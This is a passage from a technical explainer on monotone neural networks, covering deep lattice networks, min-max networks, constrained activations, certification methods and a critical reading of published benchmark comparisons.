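Both factors are nonnegative, the first because the columns of the final lattice are ordered and the second because the vertex values of lattice A are ordered. In a larger network, an input can reach the output along many paths. To get the overall slope, multiply the slopes along each path and add up the products. For a monotone input, all of these slopes are at least zero, so the sum is too. A calibrator's slope can change at its knots, but its value doesn't jump, so the output never decreases across the knots as the input increases.

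Age reaches the output through both lattices:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\cdot\frac{\partial A}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial B}\cdot\frac{\partial B}{\partial a}.$$

Here A falls with age while B eventually rises, so the total can move in either direction. The three-star car costs about €7,800 when new, €5,500 after 20 years and €8,400 after 40. The network is monotone in the rating, but its output first falls and then rises with age.

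The guarantee for the rating depends on the final lattice being increasing in A. If training reversed the first column to 1.0 and 0, the fourth star would still raise A from 0.50 to 0.55, but the price would fall from €5,500 to €5,070. So if any input to a lattice is monotone, the next layer must be monotone in that lattice's output. This rule also restricts what later layers can do with the free inputs mixed into that output, but it doesn't make the model monotone in them, because A itself can fall with age.

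### Why lattices are not stacked directly

You and colleagues prove that stacking lattices with nothing in between adds less than one might expect. *If the inputs to a multilinear lattice are themselves multilinear lattices, and no two of these share an input, then the whole stack equals one multilinear lattice on all the inputs.*

For example, let one lattice output $g = x[1]x[2]$ and another $h = x[3]x[4]$, and let a third lattice combine them as $g + h - gh$. The result is

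$$x[1]x[2] + x[3]x[4] - x[1]x[2]x[3]x[4],$$

in which no input is squared. This is true in general. Each term of the upper lattice contains, for each lower lattice $f_i$, either $f_i$ or $1 - f_i$, but never both. Since the lower lattices have no inputs in common, multiplying them can't produce a power of any input. A polynomial without such powers in $k$ inputs can always be written as a lattice with $2^k$ vertex values, namely the polynomial's values at the corners. Applying the argument layer by layer collapses a stack of any depth.

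Such a stack can still save parameters. Four lattices with four inputs each, plus a fifth that combines their outputs, have 80 vertex values in total, whereas a single lattice on all 16 inputs has 65,536. But the stack can represent only some of the functions that the single lattice can, and its output still changes linearly with each input when the others are fixed.

Placing other layers between the lattices removes this limit. A calibrator can transform the output of a lattice nonlinearly before it enters the next one. An embedding can send the same input to several lattices, which violates the condition that they share no inputs. If $g$ and $h$ both equal $x[1]$, for example, their product is $x[1]^2$. The result also doesn't apply to simplex interpolation. With simplex interpolation, two layers of lattices after a suitable embedding can approximate any partially monotone function.

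### The four experiments

Seungil You and colleagues compared DLNs with crystals on four tasks. They also tested *min-max networks*, which build a monotone function from minima and maxima of linear functions. For tasks where every input was monotone, they included an ordinary neural network with no negative weights in the comparison.

One task uses the public Adult data set to predict whether a person's income is at least $50,000. The model must be increasing in capital gains, weekly working hours, education and, more contentiously, gender, to match the wage gap. The other three tasks come from a large internet company, whose product teams chose the constraints. *User Intent* classifies what a user wants, *Rater Score* predicts the average score people gave a result, and *Usefulness* predicts whether a result contains useful information.

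| | Adult | User Intent | Rater Score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (monotone) | 90 (4) | 49 (19) | 10 (10) | 9 (9) |
| Training examples | 26,065 | 241,325 | 1,565,468 | 62,220 |
| Measure on the test set | Accuracy | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
| DLN | 86.08% | 72.48% | 1.2096 | 65.26% |
| Crystals | 85.87% | 72.01% | 1.2109 | 65.13% |
| Min-max network | 84.63% | 72.02% | 1.3447 | 63.65% |
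| Network with no negative weights | – | – | 1.3939 | 62.88% |
| *Parameters:* DLN | 40,549 | 27,903 | 81,601 | 81,051 |
| *Parameters:* crystals | 3,360 | 15,840 | 1,980 | 9,920 |
| *Parameters:* min-max network | 57,330 | 31,500 | 5,500 | 4,200 |
| *Parameters:* no negative weights | – | – | 2,341 | 2,012 |

The DLN had the best result on every task, but its lead over crystals was small. On Adult, the lead was about 34 of the 16,281 people in the test set, and on Usefulness it was about ten of 7,919 cases. You et al. report no error margins, so differences this small could be due to chance. The DLN also needed about 12 times as many parameters as crystals on Adult and 41 times as many on Rater Score. Its lead over the other two kinds of network was much larger, except on User Intent.

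To test generalisation, the User Intent experiment used training and validation data from the United States and test data from 20 other countries. The DLN's accuracy fell from 74.39% on the validation data to 72.48% on the test data, and the accuracy of crystals fell slightly more, from 74.24% to 72.01%. You et al. also tried two other DLNs. One with five ten-input lattices and a lattice as its final layer had only 16,893 parameters and reached 72.59% on the test data. The other, which had a single ten-input lattice after the embedding, reached 71.73%, lower than both crystals and the min-max network.

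Less than half of the parameters in these DLNs are in the lattices. The Rater Score network has 50 lattices with nine inputs each, so its embedding produces 450 sums. Each of the 10 inputs, 450 sums and 50 lattice outputs has a calibrator with 100 knots, which makes 51,000 calibrator parameters. The lattices have 50 × 512 = 25,600 parameters, the embedding has 4,950 and the final layer has 51, bringing the network's total to 81,601.

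Every model in these comparisons was monotone in the same inputs, so the results show which monotone design predicted best on these tasks, but not how much the constraint itself reduces accuracy.

### Smaller lattices

Later researchers tried to make the lattice layers smaller. In the factored lattices of Morioka and colleagues, each vertex value is a product of one number per input, which also makes monotonicity quick to check. If no number is negative, the table is increasing in an input when that input's numbers are in increasing order. With 20 monotone inputs and two grid points each, this takes 20 comparisons instead of over ten million.

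On the Adult dataset, a sum of two factored lattices reached 86.24% accuracy with 395 parameters, while an ordinary multilinear lattice reached 85.51% with 16,552. An ordinary lattice was too large for a task with 24 inputs, so Morioka and colleagues compared their method with 100 random lattices of ten inputs each. The factored version reached 69.53% with 19,520 parameters, while the random lattices reached 69.20% with 102,619 and took almost four times as long to train. They didn't compare factored lattices with DLNs, and they point out that a factored lattice would replace only a DLN's lattice layers, so the other layers would dominate the comparison.

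Other researchers had less success with factored lattices. In *Hierarchical Lattice Layer for Partially Monotone Neural Networks*, Yanagisawa, Miyaguchi and Katsuki report that random small lattices predicted significantly better on their data. Their own solution is to build the table over the monotone inputs only. An ordinary neural network computes the vertex values from the free inputs $p$, using the rule

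$$f(p,v) = l(p,v) + g(p,v)\,\big(1 - l(p,v)\big),$$

where $l(p,v)$ is the largest value among the vertices just below $v$, or 0 if there are none, and $g(p,v)$ is an output of the network between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one monotone input with three grid points, and the network outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25. The lowest vertex value is 0.2. The next is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the highest is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Each value covers some fraction of the remaining distance to 1, so the values are always in order and training doesn't need projection.

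With this layer, a data set with 276 inputs, three of them monotone, needs a table of only eight values for each case. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested the layer on 12 public data sets. It predicted about as well as an unconstrained network on all 12, and about as well as ordinary lattices or random ensembles of lattices. For data sets they knew little about, they looked for candidate constraints in the responses of an unconstrained network, so some constraints did not come from domain knowledge. The layer becomes impractical when many inputs are monotone. The 19 monotone inputs of User Intent would require 524,288 vertex values, each with its own network output. The layer also has no fixed table to inspect, because the values change with the free inputs.

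### Quantiles and predictive distributions

A single predicted value is sometimes not enough. A delivery company, for example, may want to know the time within which 90% of parcels will arrive, which is the 0.9 quantile of the delivery time. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a common mistake in such forecasts, in which quantiles cross, meaning that they are in the wrong order. A model may give a 90% chance of arrival within 38 minutes but only an 80% chance within 40 minutes.

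Their solution is to make the quantile level $\tau$ an extra input to a DLN and require the output to be monotone in it. Quantiles are ordered by definition, so unlike most domain priors, this constraint can't be wrong. For each training example, they draw $\tau$ at random and minimise the *pinball loss*,

$$L_\tau(y,\hat y) = \max\big(\tau(y-\hat y),\ (\tau-1)(y-\hat y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\hat y$ the prediction. At $\tau = 0.9$, predicting ten minutes too little costs 9 and predicting ten minutes too much costs 1. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction.

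The size of the lattice controls how much the shape of the distribution can vary. In a calibrated lattice with multilinear interpolation, two grid points for $\tau$ have the same effect as two grid points for distance in the car example. The other inputs can shift and stretch the distribution, but its basic shape is the same for every case. A third grid point also lets one side stretch more than the other.

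On four simulated problems, an unconstrained neural network had violation rates of 38%, 5%, 12% and 0.3%. The monotone DLN had no violations, and its error was lower on three problems and about the same on the fourth. Requiring monotonicity in $\tau$ lowered the DLN's average pinball loss on all four real data sets, though on two of them by less than the margin of error. Adding monotonicity in other inputs lowered the loss further on two data sets.

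Erdmann and colleagues extend this to time series with solar forecasts. Their DLN reserves one input of every lattice for the quantile level, so the level can interact with each piece of information from the recurrent network. They trained each model five times on data from 20 stations in southern Norway and forecast sunlight at one of them. The DLN's median forecasts had a mean absolute error of 43.3, compared with 42.6 when an unconstrained network replaced the DLN. The difference wasn't significant. About 3.1% of the quantiles crossed in the unconstrained version. The DLN's forecast intervals were also closer to their intended coverage, with an average gap of 0.061 instead of 0.075.

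The DLN did worse on a score for the whole distribution, at 29.2 against 27.7 (lower is better). Erdmann and colleagues put little weight on this score because their approximation of it rewards distributions that are too narrow. The larger drawback was the amount of computation the DLN required. It had 931,375 parameters in total and took 2.6 seconds to produce 11 quantiles on a laptop, while the unconstrained version had 346,058 and took 0.01 seconds.

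### Software

TensorFlow's lattice library provides the layers of a DLN as separate components that can be combined with other neural network layers. It also includes ready-made random and crystals ensembles. Its development has slowed. According to TensorFlow's *Releases*, version 2.1.1 contained only bug fixes, and as of October 2025 the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms showed no changes to the code since that version's release on 30 July 2024. The library also relies on an older version of Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks. That version is now kept in a separate package, and the current main version also works with PyTorch and JAX.

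At least two alternatives exist for PyTorch. Erdmann and colleagues built their forecasting model with PyTorch Lattice, and IBM's *Partially Monotone Layer* provides the hierarchical layer of Yanagisawa and colleagues.

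## What other ways are there to make a network monotone?

Most monotone networks use ordinary neural network layers rather than a table of values that must be kept in order. Researchers make these networks monotone by choosing a construction that can only produce monotone functions, by training a network and then proving that it is monotone, or by penalising violations during training and accepting that some may remain.

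### Non-negative weights

An ordinary layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed function, called the *activation*:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b).$$

If no weight in $W$ is negative and the activation $\sigma$ never decreases, the layer's outputs never fall when an input rises. The same is true of a stack of such layers. Archer and Wang restricted the weights in 1993. Later networks usually have unrestricted parameters and use their absolute values, squares or exponentials as the weights, so training needs no projection. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, a 2025 paper on patient survival, squares the weights in a network that estimates the probability that an event has happened by a given time. This probability can't fall as time passes.

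The method has a flaw when the activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which is a very common choice. *A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions.* The slope of such a function never decreases as an input rises. To see why, suppose that a unit receives a convex function $u(x)$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(u(tx + (1-t)y)\big) \le \sigma\big(t\,u(x) + (1-t)\,u(y)\big) \le t\,\sigma(u(x)) + (1-t)\,\sigma(u(y)).$$

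The first step holds because $u$ is convex and $\sigma$ is non-decreasing, and the second because ReLU is convex. The unit's output is therefore convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, so the next layer again receives convex functions. The first layer starts from weighted sums of the raw inputs, which are linear and therefore convex, and the argument repeats up to the output.

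Convexity suits the effect of distance driven on price, because cars lose value fastest when they are new, but it rules out diminishing returns. Suppose two safety stars add €800 to a car's price and four add €1,000. The closest convex function, in squared error, is a straight line that adds €100 for no stars, €600 for two and €1,100 for four. Adding more data or units can't reduce these errors.

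The older remedy is an S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, which is convex on the left and concave on the right. This removes the restriction but makes training difficult. A sigmoid's outputs are all positive, so when the weights are positive too, the sums in the next layer can get large. If 128 units each output 0.5 and the weights average 0.07, the next sum is about 4.5. The sigmoid is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.011 instead of its maximum of 0.25, and training uses the slope to adjust the weights. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, measured the average gradient in newly initialised networks. With sigmoids, it fell from 0.0019 for four layers to 0.00099 for ten. With ReLU and non-negative weights, it instead grew from 3.54 to 3,311.

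### Activations that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, fixed the convexity flaw by adding two activations. One is the mirror image of the original, $-\sigma(-z)$. For ReLU, this is $\min(0, z)$, which rises to zero and then stays flat, so it is concave. The other is a bounded activation built from the first two. Each layer divides its units among the three types in proportions the designer has to choose.

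Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation isn't necessary if layers alternate between ReLU and its mirror image. For example,

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(0, \alpha z) + 1\big)$$

rises from 0 to 1 just before $z = 0$ and is flat on both sides. The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer it gets to a sudden step. They also found that plain ReLU works if every weight is non-*positive* and the number of layers is even. The sign reversals cancel in pairs, so the network is still increasing, and every second ReLU acts as its mirror image.

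Their preferred layer lets weights have either sign:

$$\hat f(x) = W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and $W^-$ does the reverse. With ReLU, a weight of 2 contributes $2\max(0,x)$, which is flat and then rises. A weight of −2 contributes $-2\max(0,-x)$, which rises and then is flat. Both are increasing, so training can choose between them by changing the weight's sign. The average gradient in these networks was 0.010 with four layers and 1.259 with ten.

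Kim and Lee (2024), in *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks*, instead cut ReLU off at an upper limit $n$, which makes it convex at zero and concave at $n$. Their monotone inputs $x^m$ pass only through units of the form

$$h = \text{ReLU-}n\big(\exp(w)^T x^m + b\big),$$

whose weights are always positive. The free inputs go through ordinary ReLU units. A third group, called confluence units, feeds the results into the next layer's monotone units, so that free and constrained inputs can interact without any monotone input passing through a negative weight. Kim and Lee report that training time stayed nearly constant as they enlarged the network on a two-input test problem.

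Networks with cut-off activations can still fail to train. Sartor and colleagues tested one that capped activations at 6 and made weights positive by taking absolute values. Its gradients were zero everywhere, so it couldn't train. Kim and Lee's networks did train, so the outcome seems to depend on the starting weights and the rest of the design.

### Minima and maxima

The min-max network, which Sill introduced in the 1990s and Daniels and Velikova extended to partially monotone functions in 2010, takes a different route to functions that bend both ways. It computes

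$$f(x) = \min_k\ \max_j\ \big(w_{kj}^T x + b_{kj}\big), \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0.$$

Each expression in brackets is an increasing linear function. Taking the maximum of several of these functions bends the result upwards and taking the minimum bends it downwards, but in both cases the result never decreases as an input increases. In the safety example, the minimum of $400s$ and $600 + 100s$, where $s$ is the number of stars, gives exactly €0, €800 and €1,000 for zero, two and four stars.

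The drawback is that each prediction comes from just one of the linear functions. A training example therefore adjusts only that function, and one that is never selected is never adjusted. Igel (2024), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, uses smooth approximations instead. The maximum of $a_1, a_2, \dots$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j \exp(\beta a_j),$$

which approaches the true maximum as $\beta$ grows, and the minimum has a matching formula. All the linear functions then contribute to each prediction, and training can adjust all of them. One of Igel's examples estimates the dry mass of a tree's wood from the area of its crown.

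In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train Max-Monotone Networks to certify that a system such as a road network never reaches an unsafe state. The certificate is a function whose value is below a threshold at the starting states and above it at the unsafe ones, and the system's motion must never carry that value across the threshold. If the certificate is increasing and its value at the top corner of a box of states is below the threshold, it is below the threshold in the whole box. This argument does not hold if the certificate is only approximately monotone. When the system is monotone too, checks at the boundaries of finitely many cells are enough to verify the certificate. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic model with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659.

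### Integrals and monotone curves

A function with a positive slope is increasing, so another option is to let a network produce the slope. Wehenkel and Louppe did this in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2019). For one monotone input $v$ and free inputs $p$, the model is

$$f(v,p) = c(p) + \int_0^v g(t,p)\,dt, \qquad g > 0.$$

Any network can serve as $g$, with no restrictions on its weights, if its last step makes the output positive, for example by taking an exponential. $c$ can be any network. But every prediction requires an integral, which the computer approximates by evaluating $g$ at several points, and a coarse approximation can introduce small violations of monotonicity. The method is also harder to extend to several monotone inputs. One can add up a separate integral for each, but if the slope for distance also depends on the safety rating, the formula doesn't prevent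 the price from falling as the rating rises.

*Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (KANs) place a trainable one-dimensional curve on every connection, much like a calibrator, and add up the results. They are monotone if all the curves are monotone and the weights are non-negative. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, in *MonoKAN*, published in April 2026, build each curve from cubic pieces with a chosen height and slope at every knot. Putting the heights in order is not enough here. With knots one unit apart, heights of 0 and 1 and a slope of 4 at both ends, the curve rises to 0.56, falls back to 0.44 and only then rises to 1. A sufficient condition for a piece to be increasing is that its end slopes, $m_k$ and $m_{k+1}$, are non-negative and satisfy

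$$\left(\frac{m_k}{d_k}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{m_{k+1}}{d_k}\right)^2 \le 9,$$

where $d_k$ is the slope of the straight line between the two knots. In the example, the left side is 32. After each round of training, their algorithm moves heights, slopes and weights back within the limits.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, avoid this repair step. The curves in their networks are increasing whenever the coefficients $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ are in increasing order, so they set $\gamma_1 = \omega_1$ and $\gamma_k = \gamma_{k-1} + \exp(\omega_k)$. Training can then give every $\omega$ any value without breaking the order.

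### Bounding the slope

The weights can also keep both signs if something else compensates for a negative slope. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, limit the size of a network's weights so that its output $g(x)$ never changes faster than a chosen rate $\lambda$ in any input. They then add one direct connection from the monotone inputs $M$ to the output:

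$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda\sum_{i \in M} x[i].$$

The slope of $g$ in a monotone input is at least $-\lambda$ and the added term contributes $\lambda$, so the total slope is never negative. Nolte and colleagues applied the design to subatomic particle decays at CERN, among other tasks.

Since the slope of $g$ is also at most $\lambda$, the slope of $f$ can't exceed $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, driving less could add at most 0.4, or €4,000, to a car's price over the whole range, whereas in the earlier two-input lattice it adds €5,000 for a five-star car. Kim and Lee object that such a network can't learn an effect steeper than the bound. A larger $\lambda$ removes this problem, but it also allows a small change in the inputs to affect the prediction more.

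### Proving monotonicity after training

All these constructions exclude some networks that are in fact monotone. For an input between 0 and 1, take

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\, x - 0.2) - \max(0,\, x - 0.5).$$

Its slope is 0 up to 0.2, 2 from there to 0.5, and 1 afterwards. The function never falls, but its minus sign would violate a rule against negative weights. A test that accepts it has to check which ReLU units can be active together.

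Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, turn this check into an optimisation problem. In a network with one layer of ReLU units, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0, w_i^T x + b_i)$, the slope in input $d$ is the sum of $a_i w_i[d]$ over the active units. Let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if not. The lowest slope is then

$$U = \min_{x,\,z,\,d}\ \sum_i a_i\, w_i[d]\, z_i,$$

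subject to

$$l_i(1 - z_i) \le w_i^T x + b_i \le u_i z_i, \qquad z_i \in \{0,1\},$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values that $w_i^T x + b_i$ can take, and $d$ ranges over the monotone inputs. The inequalities tie each $z_i$ to the actual input. Without them, the example above could have only its second unit active, which would give a slope of −1. But any $x$ above 0.5 is also above 0.2, so that combination can't occur, and the true minimum is 0. Whenever $U \ge 0$, the network is monotone.

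This is a *mixed-integer linear programme*, a type of problem for which commercial solvers exist. In the worst case, the amount of computation doubles with each extra unit. Liu and colleagues verified networks with 100 units in under four seconds on a 48-core computer, but they consider an exact solution impractical for around 1,000 units. A solver can sometimes stop early, because any nonnegative lower bound on $U$ completes the proof.

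A network that fails the check needs more training. Liu and colleagues add a penalty on negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random points in each training step, and multiply the penalty's weight by ten each time the network fails. They also had to include a small margin in the penalty, because without it the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero. The networks that passed still had many negative weights. In one, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

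A deeper network can be verified by splitting its layers into pairs and checking each pair separately. This keeps the problems small but requires every pair to be monotone, which brings back some of the rigidity that verification was meant to avoid. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) proposes another way to certify trained networks. *SMiLE* (2025) extends provable enforcement to other properties that compare a network's outputs on different inputs, such as robustness to small input changes.

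*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman et al., 2020) introduces COMET, a method that searches for violations instead. COMET uses a solver that either finds a pair of inputs whose predictions are in the wrong order or proves that there is none. It adds the pairs it finds to the training data with corrected outcomes and trains the network again. Since retraining may never remove every violation, COMET also repairs the network's predictions.

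The used-car example at the start shows how such a repair works. A flexible model predicted €8,000 for a car with 80,000 km and €8,600 for the same car with 100,000 km. One repair replaces each prediction with the highest prediction among otherwise identical cars driven at least as far, which raises the first estimate to €8,600. The other uses the lowest prediction among otherwise identical cars driven no further, which lowers the second estimate to €8,000. Either repair gives a monotone function. In the first, the set of cars driven at least as far shrinks as the distance rises, so the highest prediction in it can't increase. Kim and Lee point out that the extra search slows down every prediction and requires a great deal of computation as the network grows.

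### Penalties without proof

A penalty alone is the easiest method to add to an existing network. Akhil Gupta and colleagues proposed a *point-wise loss* in 2019 that adds

$$\rho \sum_{n}\sum_{d \in M} \max\!\left(0,\ -\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x[d]}\right)$$

to the usual training loss, where $x_n$ are the training examples and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sill and Abu-Mostafa had compared outputs at pairs of points, whereas this version looks at the slope at each example. PenDer, a later method from the same group, also penalises slopes and curvature to obtain other shapes, such as diminishing returns.

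The penalty can be zero while the model still violates the constraint. If the training data contain cars with 60,000 and 100,000 km, the predicted price may fall at both points but rise between 75,000 and 85,000. Liu and colleagues use random points, which cover the gaps better but still leave some. Response curves can also miss violations. For one person in a data set of criminal records, a network trained with a penalty appeared monotone when Liu and colleagues varied each constrained input separately. When they changed several at once, they found a case with lower values on those inputs and a higher predicted risk.

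### How the methods compare on shared data

The *MonoKAN* paper has a recent comparison that includes DLNs, with parameter counts for three of its five data sets. COMPAS contains the records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Four of its 13 inputs are monotone, all of them counts of earlier offences. Blog Feedback predicts the number of comments on a blog post from 276 inputs, eight of them monotone. Loan Defaulter has 28 inputs and five constraints, Auto MPG predicts fuel economy under three constraints, and Heart Disease predicts illness under two. Each figure is an average over repeated runs, followed by the standard deviation, with the number of parameters in brackets:

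| Method | COMPAS, accuracy (%) | Blog Feedback, root mean squared error | Loan Defaulter, accuracy (%) | Auto MPG, mean squared error | Heart Disease, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLN | 67.9 ± 0.3 (31,403) | 0.161 ± 0.001 (27,903) | 65.1 ± 0.2 (29,949) | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2 |
| Crystals | 66.3 ± 0.1 (25,840) | 0.164 ± 0.002 (15,840) | 65.0 ± 0.1 (16,940) | – | – |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1 (42,000) | 0.163 ± 0.001 (27,700) | 64.9 ± 0.1 (29,000) | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4 |
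| Non-negative weights | 67.3 ± 0.9 (23,112) | 0.168 ± 0.001 (8,492) | 65.1 ± 0.1 (8,502) | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 68.8 ± 0.2 (23,112) | 0.158 ± 0.001 (8,492) | 65.2 ± 0.1 (8,502) | – | – |
| COMET | – | – | – | 8.81 ± 1.81 | 86 ± 3 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 65.3 ± 0.0 (2,317) | 0.156 ± 0.001 (1,101) | 65.0 ± 0.0 (577) | 9.05 ± 0.25 | 86 ± 1 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 68.7 ± 0.0 (37) | 0.158 ± 0.003 (177) | 65.3 ± 0.0 (753) | 6.23 ± 0.50 | 81 ± 3 |
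| MonoKAN | 69.0 ± 0.0 (4,101) | 0.155 ± 0.000 (8,546) | 65.3 ± 0.1 (1,926) | 6.18 ± 0.02 | 89 ± 0 |

Polo-Molina and colleagues say that they reran the networks of Runje and Shankaranarayana and of Nolte and colleagues, but they don't say this about DLNs. Their DLN figures for the first three data sets exactly match those of Liu and colleagues from 2020. The DLN figures for Auto MPG and Heart Disease also appear unchanged in the 2025 comparison by Sartor and colleagues. So no one seems to have retuned the DLNs in years, while each new method was tested with its designers' best settings.

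Even the copied parameter counts are doubtful. For Blog Feedback, Liu and colleagues list 27,903 parameters for the DLN and 15,840 for crystals. Seungil You and colleagues had earlier reported exactly these two numbers for User Intent, which has 49 inputs, while Blog Feedback has 276. Each model is very unlikely to have needed the same number of parameters for both tasks.

On Blog Feedback, MonoKAN's lead over the DLN is 0.006, about six times the DLN's standard deviation. On Auto MPG, the DLN's error is more than twice MonoKAN's, a gap of about three standard deviations. Variation between runs can't explain differences this large. On Loan Defaulter, the lead is 0.2 percentage points, no more than the DLN's standard deviation, and on Heart Disease it is only one and a half standard deviations.

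The COMPAS result is harder to judge. The 1.1-point lead is several times the variation between runs, but it amounts to about 14 people in a test set of about 1,235. Sampling error alone gives a single accuracy figure from a test set that size a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing the two models' errors person by person would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

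Polo-Molina and colleagues conclude that MonoKAN beats the best earlier method on four of the five data sets and equals it on the fifth. But most of the improvements are tiny: 0.2 points on COMPAS, 0.001 on Blog Feedback and 0.05 on Auto MPG, where the earlier method's standard deviation is 0.50. On Blog Feedback and Loan Defaulter, they tried both MonoKAN and the network of Nolte and colleagues with all the inputs and with only the 20 or 15 most useful ones, then reported the better result for each network. The DLN figures don't reflect this option.

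Reported accuracy can vary more between papers than between methods. On COMPAS, the network of Runje and Shankaranarayana scores 65.3% in the rerun but 69.2% in the table of Sartor and colleagues. This 3.9-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table above. The network of Nolte and colleagues scores 81% on Heart Disease in one paper and 90% in the other. Sartor and colleagues report that their own network has the best or joint best result on all five data sets, including 69.5% on COMPAS and 94% on Heart Disease, but their table omits parameter counts and repeats the old DLN figures.

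### The case against lattices

The most common criticism of lattices is their size. Liu and colleagues write that DLNs need many parameters to perform well, and the comparison supports this even if some of the counts are wrong. On COMPAS, a network with 37 parameters did slightly better than a DLN with 31,403. Liu and colleagues also fitted 27 two-input functions with models of various sizes, and their networks had lower errors than DLNs. *MERIT* (2025), which presents a model for ranking hotels, also says that DLNs can improve precision but add complexity.

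Later designs, such as the factored lattices of Morioka and colleagues and the hierarchical layer of Yanagisawa and colleagues, partly address this by shrinking the table. Neither appears in the comparisons by Polo-Molina and colleagues or Sartor and colleagues, which cover the lattice designs of 2016 and 2017. Krasnov and colleagues tested the hierarchical layer on artificial polynomials with two, four and six inputs. Its errors were 0.03, 0.03 and 0.10, compared with 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 for Igel's smooth min-max network.

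Liu and colleagues argue that specially designed monotone networks are often too restrictive and hard to implement, and that DLNs can't be trained together with a network that processes images. Their evidence is a chest X-ray task in which the model receives an image and four other inputs. Their own network reached 66.3% when they trained it together with the image network, compared with 65.4% for a DLN on fixed image features. With fixed image features, their network reached only 62.3%, about three points below the DLN, so its lead came from the joint training.

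Mathematically, a lattice can be trained jointly with earlier layers because its output is differentiable with respect to its inputs almost everywhere, which lets gradients pass back through it. The hierarchical layer removes one of the main implementation difficulties by avoiding projection.

Akhil Gupta and colleagues reported that their point-wise loss produced smoother curves than DLNs, which tended to respond in steps. One possible reason is that projection during training often makes neighbouring values equal, so the function is flat between them. A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise looks like a step, even though a lattice function is continuous. A bank customer's credit score might stay the same for several thousand euros of extra income and then change sharply over the next few hundred.

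The smoothness of a deep lattice network's curves depends partly on its settings. Using fewer knots or penalizing sudden changes in slope would make them smoother but somewhat less flexible. Min-max networks and ReLU networks also produce piecewise linear functions, which have corners where the pieces meet. If a smooth response is essential, monotone cubic curves or the integral of a positive function are better suited.

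### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends largely on whether the network is already trained. For a small, trained ReLU network, verification can show that it is monotone without changing it. For a large network, a penalty may be the only computationally feasible option, so the application must tolerate occasional violations. A recommendation system can probably tolerate a few results in slightly the wrong order, but a safety certificate requires that there be no violations.

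The number of monotone inputs matters most when choosing a method for a new model. An integral works well for one monotone input, such as time in a survival curve. With dozens, the layers of Sartor and colleagues or of Kim and Lee avoid the growing tables of lattices and the solvers needed for verification, and they train like ordinary networks. A bound on the slope is a good choice when small measurement errors must not change the prediction much, provided someone can say how steep the true effects are.

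The reasons to choose a lattice are mostly ones other than accuracy, such as interpretability. *MERIT* uses monotonicity so that hotel owners can understand the ranking rule and see how to improve their position. For a purpose like this, a lattice may be worth a small loss in accuracy because its parameters are themselves predicted values. In a DLN with several layers, however, only some of the parameters have such a direct meaning.

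## Can monotone networks represent every monotone function?

A construction that rules out every violation may also rule out functions that are perfectly monotone. ReLU networks with non-negative weights, for example, can't represent diminishing returns, however large they are. Mathematicians call a class of networks without such gaps a *universal approximator*. For monotone networks, this means that for every continuous monotone function $f$ on inputs between 0 and 1, and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, the class contains a network $N$ with

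$$|N(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The definition does not limit the size of $N$, so a class can be universal and still need networks too large for any computer to store.

### Building a surface from planes

Sill proved that min-max networks are universal for functions that are increasing in every input. The proof lays a grid over the inputs and gives each grid point $s$ its own group of planes. One plane is horizontal, at height $f(s)$. For each input there is also a steep plane that passes through the same height at $s$ and rises with that input alone. The group outputs the highest of its planes:

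$$g_s(x) = f(s) + \gamma\,\max\big(0,\ x[1]-s[1],\ \dots,\ x[D]-s[D]\big).$$

The group's output $g_s(x)$ equals $f(s)$ when no input in $x$ exceeds its value in $s$, and rises steeply once any input does. The slope $\gamma$ is large enough for the group to reach the overall maximum of $f$ within one grid step. The network outputs the lowest $g_s(x)$ across all groups.

For any $x$, let $s^-$ and $s^+$ be the lowest and highest corners of its grid cell. The group at $s^+$ outputs $f(s^+)$, so the network's output is at most $f(s^+)$. It is also at least $f(s^-)$, because every group's output is. If a grid point is below $s^-$ on some input, its group has reached the overall maximum. Every other group outputs at least $f(s^-)$ because $f$ is monotone. The true value $f(x)$ also lies between $f(s^-)$ and $f(s^+)$, so the error is at most the rise of $f$ across one cell.

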